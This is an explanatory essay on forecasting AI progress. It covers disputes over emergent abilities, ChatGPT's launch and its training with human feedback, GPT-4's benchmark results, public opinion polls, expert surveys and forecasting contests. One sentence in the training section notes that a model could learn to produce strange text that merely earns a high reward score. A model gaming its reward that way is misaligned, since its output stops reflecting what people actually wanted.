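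Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award for this work at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his colleagues were more careful, writing that language models may still have real emergent abilities.

It also concedes that the best measure depends on what people want. If the correct sum is 4,237, an answer of 9,237 has only one wrong digit but is useless. Strict scoring can therefore be the right way to decide whether to rely on a model, even when it poorly predicts how the next model will perform.

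### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought this work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right.

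*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence of real thresholds. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them repeatedly during training, so they could compare each score with the model's loss at the time. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. Scores on these stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

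Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams using the probability the model gave to the correct option, which gives credit for small improvements, and the threshold was still there. They also used the Brier score, one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues had relied on. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. With four options, a model that gives each one a probability of 25% scores 0.75, while a model that gives 100% to a randomly chosen option averages 1.5. A model's score could improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 just because the model became less confident, without learning anything about the answers. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that small models are gradually learning a task.

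Once the loss fell below the threshold, however, the scores climbed gradually. Du and colleagues had found a point where scores start to improve, which is closer to a change of rate than to a sudden jump. The threshold of 2.2 also doesn't apply to other companies' models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the software splits it into tokens.

Even a real threshold may be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took small models that still did no better than chance and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The researchers varied the number of examples, fitted a curve to the results, and used it to estimate when models would acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

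They tried the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already shown the jump. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. This is useful, but the range is short, since the full GPT-3 used about 13 times as much computation as the version with 13 billion weights. The method also works only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

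Chance matters too, but its effect is hard to see because training a large model is so expensive that developers usually train only one at each size. To study this effect, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers, and reported the results in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). At each size, they changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on numbers with 40.

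At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and others had not. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network at each size could therefore see either a smooth rise or a leap, depending on the random seeds. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced strict scoring with a continuous measure, so strict scoring alone did not create them.

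They saw something similar in real language models. They made 80 copies of a model with 0.5 billion weights, gave each a new, random final layer, and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored 25% or more, while others scored close to zero, much worse than guessing, because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. A model with 1.5 billion weights did roughly as well as guessing, or better, every time. So part of a jump on a multiple-choice test can come from learning the format rather than the subject.

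Zhao and colleagues disagree with both sides. They argue that the jumps in individual models are real, but that the size at which a jump occurs depends partly on chance. They did find one abrupt threshold in the addition experiment, where some networks began to succeed once they had three layers. Most networks succeeded only at a much larger size. These results come from small or partly retrained networks, because training a frontier model 80 times would be too expensive.

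The dispute remains open, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a different sceptical argument, that the supposed new abilities come from memory, knowledge of language and the general ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. But *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation of the model. Strict scoring probably explains much of the jump in arithmetic, but not the thresholds that Du and colleagues found or the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found.

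### What a jump on one task says about another

If scoring creates a jump, its timing depends on details such as the length of the answer and how many mistakes the scorer allows. A jump in three-digit addition should then hardly change anyone's forecast for answering questions in Persian. Per-token accuracy is a much better guide. A model that gets 99% of tokens right will complete 90% of 10-token answers correctly, but only 37% of 100-token answers. If its error rate falls to one token in a thousand, it will get 90% of the 100-token answers right. Someone who tracks the error rate can predict this jump, and would gain very little from knowing that the shorter answers had jumped first.

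If abilities appear when a model's loss falls below a threshold, a jump on one test is somewhat better evidence of jumps on others. Du and colleagues' models began to improve on all four late-starting tests at about the same loss, so a model that had begun to improve on one had probably begun to improve on the rest. But two of the four tests used the same mathematical problems in different languages. The improvements also started together rather than one after another, so they are no evidence that another set of abilities will appear at the next size up. Du and colleagues warn that larger models may not reach any new thresholds.

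All these experiments measure progress against size, computation or loss, but forecasters usually want a date. An ability that grows smoothly with size can still look like a leap to the public if a company's next model is ten times as large as its last, though it would look gradual if the company released five models in between. To predict when an ability will appear, forecasters therefore need to estimate spending and release plans as well as a scaling law.

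The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 also leave out some important sources of progress. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computation to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Larger initial training runs still help, but a law that relates loss to weights and text cannot predict what these techniques will add. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

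There was already an example in 2022. Wei and colleagues noted that human raters preferred a model with only 1.3 billion weights, further trained on human feedback, to much larger models. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT.

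## November 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT and what the public came to expect

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that anyone with a free account could chat with on a web page. Unlike AlexNet and AlphaGo, ChatGPT had no record to beat, because OpenAI published no benchmark scores with it. Judging how large a leap it was therefore requires comparing it with what OpenAI and its rivals already had.

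### What OpenAI added

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and developers could pay to use it in their own programs. According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), ChatGPT was built on a model that had finished training in early 2022 and belonged to a newer series, GPT-3.5. VentureBeat reported at the time that OpenAI had also used human feedback to train another model in the series, davinci-003, which it offered to developers.

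Chatbots were not new either. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Google's Meena and LaMDA were good at conversation but suited to fun uses such as playing a character rather than practical ones such as fixing code. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* pointed to DeepMind's Sparrow, which had learned from human feedback, like ChatGPT, and could also search the internet.

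A model that has only learned to predict text makes an awkward assistant. If someone types a question, it may respond with more questions, because that is a plausible continuation. OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described the method for InstructGPT, a family of models based on GPT-3 that preceded ChatGPT.

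They hired 40 contractors. Using about 13,000 prompts with answers that people had written, they first trained the model to imitate good answers. The model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give each answer a score r, so that

chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

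where σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for test questions. If A scores two points higher than B, the chance is 88%.

In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to increase

r − β·log(p_new ÷ p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the model now gives to its answer, p_old is the probability it gave before this step, and β is a constant. The second term penalizes the model for drifting too far from its earlier version. Without it, the model could learn to produce strange text that happens to earn a high score.

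Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples, contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. So some of what looked like a new ability was already in GPT-3, and a skilled user could bring it out. Feedback training made that skill less necessary, and it also made the model more reliable. On tasks where the answer should have relied only on the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

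OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on conversations in which a trainer wrote both sides, and had trainers rank alternative replies. Schulman thought the chat format made training easier. Contractors had found it hard to say what a helpful continuation of a text would be, but they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user's question assumed that Columbus had arrived in America in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited he was to visit, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

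Patel asked whether an outsider could have built ChatGPT from OpenAI's public tools. Schulman said that someone able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close after several rounds of training, though it would not have been trivial. He said that adding a chat page to OpenAI's other recent feedback-trained model would also have come fairly close, although that model was less accurate about facts and its own limits. By this account, most of ChatGPT's leap was the public seeing an ability that already existed, as with the Paris Gun. Someone who had used GPT-3.5 through the developer tools in November 2022 had much less reason to revise a forecast than someone who knew of chatbots only from customer service.

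### OpenAI's surprise and the 100 million users

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. According to a passage from *The Atlantic* that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes on his blog, some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Many other employees did not notice the launch. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later tweeted that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days.

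Brockman told *Forbes* that "None of us were that enamored by" ChatGPT (Willison 2025). One reason was GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022. Schulman recalls that people at the company forgot about chat for a while once they saw what GPT-4 could do. Brockman wrote that the team expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4 (Teo, *ChatGPT just turned one*). William Fedus, a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that Meta had quickly withdrawn its Galactica chatbot only a week before ChatGPT's launch, after it produced false information.

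Even afterwards, the staff struggled to explain what had happened. "Like, honestly, we don't understand", said Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, in an interview that Futurism quotes. Schulman had expected people to find ChatGPT intuitive, but not that it would become so popular. The staff knew better than anyone what the model could do but had misjudged demand, so their surprise is no evidence that its abilities had jumped.

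The best-known measure of that demand is 100 million users in two months. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) attributed the number only to "some estimates". The estimate came from the investment bank UBS, which used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported that UBS estimated 100 million monthly users and about 13 million visitors a day in January. Gizmodo gave December figures of 57 million a month and about 6 million a day.

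The estimate of 100 million is rough. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives a figure of 123 million from the same bank's note and calls it both unique visitors and active users. Many of these people were probably just trying ChatGPT out, since with 13 million visitors on an average day and 100 million over the month, the average visitor came on about four days in January.

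In March 2023, the Pew Research Center polled adults in the United States and found that 14% had tried ChatGPT. That is about 36 million people, which makes the January estimate of 100 million users worldwide plausible. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to the timeline in Gergely's *Inside OpenAI*, but a weekly count from ten months later cannot confirm the January estimate.

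ChatGPT did not set an outright record for growth. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, Korzekwa (2023) traced the claim of a record to UBS analysts, who had said only that they could not remember an app growing so fast. The game Pokémon GO reached 100 million downloads in 27 days in 2016, while ChatGPT took about 61 days to reach 100 million users. Korzekwa expected download counts to run higher than counts of monthly users, which tilts the comparison toward Pokémon GO, but he concluded that ChatGPT had grown substantially more slowly. He still considered ChatGPT an outlier, especially because he found no news articles about it from before its launch, whereas Pokémon GO had months of publicity.

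### The companies that followed

Other companies reacted within weeks. The Week's *2023*, a review of the year, reports that Microsoft had invested more than $3 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and agreed to a further $10 billion deal in January. Microsoft then added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Google's executives declared a "code red" and rushed out a chatbot called Bard. Google later admitted that it had not thought Bard was ready for the public.

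According to an article carried by the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to release their own systems. The institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, called the competition a race to the bottom. A leap in popularity could plausibly affect later progress in this way, because ChatGPT's popularity brought in money as well as competitors. Teo notes that funding for AI start-ups held up in 2023 while overall start-up funding declined.

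However, the first wave of releases made progress look faster than it was, because companies were releasing systems they already had. Bard, for example, ran on a version of LaMDA, which Google had announced in 2021.

### What GPT-4 changed

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. Microsoft confirmed the same day that the new Bing had been running on it for five weeks, so some people had already used GPT-4 without knowing it.

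OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and with the best earlier systems. The third column below includes systems that other researchers had built or tuned for a particular test.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Best earlier system | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 75.2% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval, short Python programs | 48.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% |
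| GSM-8K, school mathematics | 57.1% | 87.3% | 92.0% |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic (score out of 100) | 64.1 | 88.4 | 80.9 |

GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3.5 on all four benchmarks. It beat the best specialised systems by a large margin only on MMLU, and it was behind on DROP. Its school mathematics result also benefited from training on part of that benchmark's practice set. Still, it was impressive that one general model had matched or beaten several specialised systems, even where the scores were close.

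The leap on MMLU can be roughly sized with the method AI Impacts uses for discontinuities. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in September 2020, in the paper that introduced the test. By October 2022 the record was 75.2%, a rise of about 15 points a year. GPT-4 added 11.2 points, or nine months of progress at that rate, in five months, so it was about four months ahead of the trend. If every halving of the error counts as an equal step, it was about thirteen months ahead. Dating GPT-4 to August 2022, when it finished training, would increase both figures, because the 75.2% record did not yet exist. On any of these assumptions, GPT-4 was far less than ten years ahead of the trend.

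GPT-4's exam results attracted more attention than its benchmark scores. On a simulation of the bar exam that most US lawyers must pass, it scored 298 out of 400, compared with 213 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI estimated that this put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile of test-takers and GPT-3.5 at about the 10th. A reanalysis by Martínez, summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test-takers and the 45th percentile of those who qualified as lawyers. On the written parts, it was only at the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers.

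The improvement was uneven. On a calculus exam for American school students, marked from 1 to 5, the score rose from 1 to 4. On the equivalent exam in English literature, both models scored 2. In competitive programming on the website Codeforces, both ranked below the 5th percentile of human competitors.

At least one group had forecast the bar exam result. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* tested GPT-3.5 on a full practice version of the multiple-choice part. The model answered 50.3% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and already reached the passing rate in two subjects. When it was asked to rank the options, the right answer was among its top two 71% of the time and among its top three 88% of the time. The paper concluded from these results that a language model would probably pass that part of the exam in the near future.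 This forecast relied on how close GPT-3.5 already was to the threshold, and did not require assuming that ChatGPT's release made another leap more likely.

OpenAI had a more formal forecast of its own. It fitted the curve

loss = a·Cᵇ + c

where C is the amount of computation used in training, to models that used at most one ten-thousandth as much as GPT-4. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own computer code. OpenAI also predicted how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of the computation. It registered these predictions before the training finished, which makes them more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. It had left out the 15 hardest problems, though, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

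GPT-4 followed the trend on the measures OpenAI had chosen to predict. Outsiders could not have made the same predictions because OpenAI kept the model's size and training computation secret. The release could therefore surprise the public even where OpenAI had expected the results.

Users noticed less of a difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than one might expect from the exam scores. Contractors who compared the two models' answers to 5,214 real prompts, without knowing which model had written which, preferred GPT-4's 70.2% of the time. That is a lead of about 150 Elo points. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 was about 300 points, or 155 when GPT-3 had a good prompt. The prompts and contractors were different, so the comparison is loose, but feedback training seems to have mattered to users at least as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

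On multiple-choice exams, however, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after feedback training. That fits the view that the training mainly makes existing knowledge easier to use. Progress that people notice in conversation can therefore come at a different time from progress in what a model knows, and a forecast of one can be wrong about the other.

### A leap every few months?

People who discovered language models through ChatGPT saw two leaps in three and a half months, the second being GPT-4. That interval reflects OpenAI's release schedule, so it is a poor basis for expecting three or four leaps a year. The model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, and GPT-4 finished that August, roughly half a year later. GPT-4 was released almost three years after GPT-3.

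People who followed the field were less likely to make this mistake, since they were already expecting GPT-4 when ChatGPT unexpectedly appeared. In early December 2022, AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) reported that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "while the world waits for GPT-4".

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The letter contained no numerical forecast, but a six-month pause would have little purpose unless somebody might otherwise train such a system soon. The letter is therefore reasonable evidence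 that its supporters took fast progress seriously, though they may have done so before GPT-4, since several had warned about advanced AI for years.

The letter described AI developers as unable to predict their own systems. OpenAI had just reported predicting GPT-4's loss very accurately. Both claims could be right, since OpenAI also wrote that some abilities remained hard to predict.

OpenAI had also worried that GPT-4 would make its competitors hurry. Before the release, it asked forecasters how to reduce this risk, and they suggested waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly. OpenAI commented that recent experience had shown the limits of a quiet launch when a new ability is easy to use, and ChatGPT is an obvious example of this.

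In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI released no new generation that year. When Patel interviewed Schulman in 2024, Patel raised the worry that AI might have reached a plateau, because no model since GPT-4 seemed significantly better. Schulman replied that he wouldn't read much into the gap, since a new generation takes a long time to prepare and train. For the same reason, the short interval before GPT-4 was a poor guide to when the next leap would come.

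### Awareness, worry and expectation

Most polls didn't measure whether the public shared this expectation of rapid leaps. People can know about ChatGPT without worrying about it. They can also worry that today's chatbots might spread false information or replace workers, even if they don't expect AI to get much better.

Public awareness grew quickly but remained shallow. In a March 2023 Pew survey, 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT, about four times the share who had tried it. The share who had heard "a lot" about AI in general rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% the following summer.

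Pew has the best series of surveys on worry about AI. In each survey, it asked a national panel of American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

| | 1–7 November 2021 | 12–18 December 2022 | 31 July–6 August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10,260 | 11,004 | 11,201 |
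| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% |

The December survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot already had millions of users, yet concern had hardly changed in a year. Concern then rose by 14 points in under eight months, far more than sampling error could explain in surveys of this size. The timing suggests that first impressions of ChatGPT mattered less than what followed, or that news of it took time to spread. The period between the surveys included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, months of news coverage and a public statement by leading researchers that AI could threaten human survival. The poll results don't show how much each of these contributed to the rise.

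Greater awareness alone doesn't explain the increase. The share of people who were more concerned than excited rose 16 points, from 31% to 47%, among those who had heard a lot about AI, and 19 points among those who had heard a little.

In surveys by the polling company Ipsos, the share of people who said that AI products and services made them nervous rose from 39% in late 2021 to 52% in mid-2023. The share who expected such products to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years rose less, from 60% to 66%. Most respondents had therefore expected profound change before ChatGPT existed. The first survey covered 28 countries and the second 31, so small changes may partly reflect who took part.

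Even the Ipsos question about the future does not measure whether people expected further leaps. Someone could expect AI to change their life profoundly just because existing AI would spread to more workplaces and phones, or because AI would improve steadily.

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, came closer to asking about speed in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It surveyed 1,232 American adults in late 2021 and two more groups of about 1,100 each between April and July 2023. In 2023, about half of those who answered a question on the pace of AI development thought it was too fast, and very few thought it was too slow. But people who think the current pace is too fast might still expect progress to slow down.

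AIMS also asked when AI would become sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as feelings. In 2023, the median answer was five years. That is very soon, but it is hard to interpret as a forecast of ability, because about one in five respondents thought some AI systems were already sentient. Fluent conversation could have given them that impression, however fast they expected AI to progress.

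To find out whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 led people to expect more leaps, pollsters would have needed to ask the same people before and after each release how capable they expected AI to be a year or two later. Hardly any polls had asked the public anything like this before November 2022, and the surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release are too far apart to isolate its effect. AI researchers' expectations have a better baseline because several hundred researchers predicted in the summer of 2022 when future advances would happen.

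## After ChatGPT: how expert forecasts moved and how they scored

AI Impacts, the group that collected historical discontinuities, also runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. It has asked them nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so, unlike the public polls, they let us compare answers from before and after its release.

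### The AI Impacts surveys

For each survey, AI Impacts emailed researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and from 2023 they also included three more conferences and a journal. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. A separate random group estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour.

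The table gives the year by which the combined forecast puts the chance at 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts published the latest survey only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

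Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved, and the date for full automation moved later by almost three decades. The 2016 survey took place just after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, so it can't show how that match changed opinion. But AlphaGo Zero, the scaling laws and GPT-3 all arrived before the 2022 survey, and they did not noticeably bring the combined dates forward. Another team's survey is consistent with this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in late 2019 researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, under a slightly looser definition. That team surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again and added new people, who held similar views.

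Then the HLMI date moved thirteen years in one year. The wording can't explain this, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones. The wider range of venues is a more plausible explanation, but Grace and colleagues found that it had no notable effect on opinion. So researchers do seem to have changed their minds. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious reasons, though a yearly survey can't separate their effects from those of the year's other AI news.

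### How large the change of mind was

The thirteen-year shift partly reflects how AI Impacts combines the answers. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve through each person's three points to get a probability for every future year, then average all the curves. The 50% year is when the average curve crosses 50%.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. These choices can matter a lot when opinions vary widely. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answer for full automation of labour was 100 years, while the combined curve took about 120 years to reach 50%.

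Because researchers disagree so much, the average curve rises slowly, and a modest increase in probability can move the 50% year a long way. The 2022 curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points gives a 33% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 2023 curve reached 50% in 2047, so by this rough estimate, the thirteen-year shift amounts to the average researcher raising the probability of HLMI by that year from about a third to a half. The 10% year moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

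Forecasts for particular tasks also moved less. Respondents in both years estimated when AI would manage each of 32 tasks, and the average date moved only one year earlier. The dates for 21 tasks moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, so researchers did not respond to ChatGPT by expecting everything sooner. Most of the tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, which left less room for their dates to move.

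### Seventy years between two wordings

Respondents to the 2023 survey predicted that full automation of labour would come 69 years after HLMI, which is very odd. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI.

The most plausible explanation is framing, where the way a question is asked changes the answer even though the substance stays the same. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find it harder to imagine a world without human workers than someone who has only read the phrase "every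 task".

Grace and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but they list some other differences. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Some respondents may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work than tasks, or estimated when employers would actually replace all workers, although the question was about when this would be feasible.

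A second framing effect is easier to isolate. Half the respondents gave years for three set probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for three set future years. In 2023, the forecasts for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years in the group that named years and after 34 years in the group that named probabilities. AI Impacts weights the two groups equally because it doesn't know which is more accurate.

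So the surveys are a poor guide to the date of HLMI but a much better one to changes of opinion, because the same framing effects were present each time. Even the 34-year answer in 2023 was shorter than the combined 37-year answer AI Impacts originally published for 2022.

The two wordings also give much more similar proportional changes than dates. Counting from the year of each survey, HLMI went from 38 years away in 2022 to 24 in 2023, and full automation went from 142 to 93, so both waits shrank by just over a third. The date for full automation moved 48 years and the date for HLMI only 13, mainly because full automation had been so much further away. By December 2024, the wait for HLMI had shrunk by another quarter and the wait for full automation by another fifth.

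### Who answered

One reader objected, in a comment on Grace's summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened a survey about its future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the related concern that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both kinds of selection could make the forecast dates too early. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about features such as location or seniority, but nobody can directly check the opinions of people who didn't reply.

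Selection bias could produce a false shift only if it changed from one survey to the next. The response rate fell by only two points between 2022 and 2023, so that drop probably explains little of the thirteen-year shift. Between 2023 and 2024, the response rate fell by a third and the date moved by only five years, so the latest shift is less certain. The surveys may also be biased in the other direction. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because these companies now publish less at the venues it draws on.

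### Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus provides a more continuous record. Anyone can join, enter a forecast and revise it anytime, and the site displays a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In its main question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), forecasters predict when a single system will first pass four tests, including a long conversation with judges who try to distinguish it from a human and the assembly of a model car. This is a lower bar than HLMI, since a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs.

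In a widely repeated comparison, the Metaculus date moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within about a year, which would be twice as large as the shift in the AI Impacts surveys. But the date had already been near 2032 in November 2020, so after the fall it was little different from what it had been then.

According to readings that users wrote down at the time, the forecast rose from about 2032 in 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, and stood at about 2042 shortly before a sudden fall to 2036 in April 2022. None of these readings is close to 2057, so the popular comparison probably started from a brief peak. The large fall in April 2022 came more than seven months before ChatGPT, just after several impressive research papers had appeared. One user wondered whether the earlier rise reflected disappointment that OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, which would mean that the absence of a leap moved the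 forecast about as much as the later leaps did.

New forecasters could also explain the April 2022 fall. That month, the number of people forecasting on the AGI question rose from 284 to 354. If nobody already there changed their mind, and all 70 newcomers chose dates early enough to lower the median as far as possible, the new median would be the 177th earliest of the 354 forecasts. Since 70 of the earlier forecasts would come from newcomers, it would be the 107th earliest of the original 284. The displayed date would have moved from the middle of the old group to about its 38th percentile.

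Opinions on AGI were so widely spread that this could lower a simple median by up to six years. The extra weight on recent forecasts could make the effect larger. The calculation doesn't show that newcomers did cause the fall, and testing that would require following the same people through the month. Still, a news story can bring impressed readers to a forecasting site, and their forecasts will lower the median even if the story convinced nobody who was already there.

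AI Impacts invites people to its surveys based on their publications, so a burst of publicity is less likely to change its sample. This makes the surveys better evidence that ChatGPT changed informed opinion, although they are too infrequent to show when the change happened.

### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

Judging whether the new forecasts were better than the old ones requires forecasts whose outcomes are now known. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on the site Hypermind. Participants predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022.

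| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems for school students | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The biggest surprise was MATH, where forecasters expected the best score to rise about 6 points from 6.9% and it rose 43. They had also predicted a score of just over 50% for June 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high, but AI systems reached it three years early. The forecasts for language and mathematics were too low, the forecast for video was close, and the forecast for altered images was slightly too high. The contestants had mainly underestimated what large language models were about to do, rather than AI in general.

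The surprise on MATH came entirely from one model, Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It wrote out its reasoning many times for each problem and chose the most common answer. Google announced it days before the contest's deadline and listed 6.9% as the best previously published result. If the deadline had been a week earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A forecast for a fixed date can therefore look very wrong or nearly right depending on when one company publishes. MMLU is better evidence that forecasters tend to expect too little progress, because DeepMind's Chinchilla had reached 67.5% three months before the deadline.

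The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts on AI and other sources of catastrophic risk. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts on questions that had been settled by then. The table shows the average probability that superforecasters and AI experts had given to the actual outcomes.

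| Subject of the forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events that a good forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. One such event is weak evidence of poor forecasting, and the four questions are not independent, because a general improvement in language models would raise all four results. But the forecasts erred in the same direction on all four questions, and superforecasters did worse than AI experts on each. Their skill at forecasting elections or wars apparently did not make up for knowing less about the technology.

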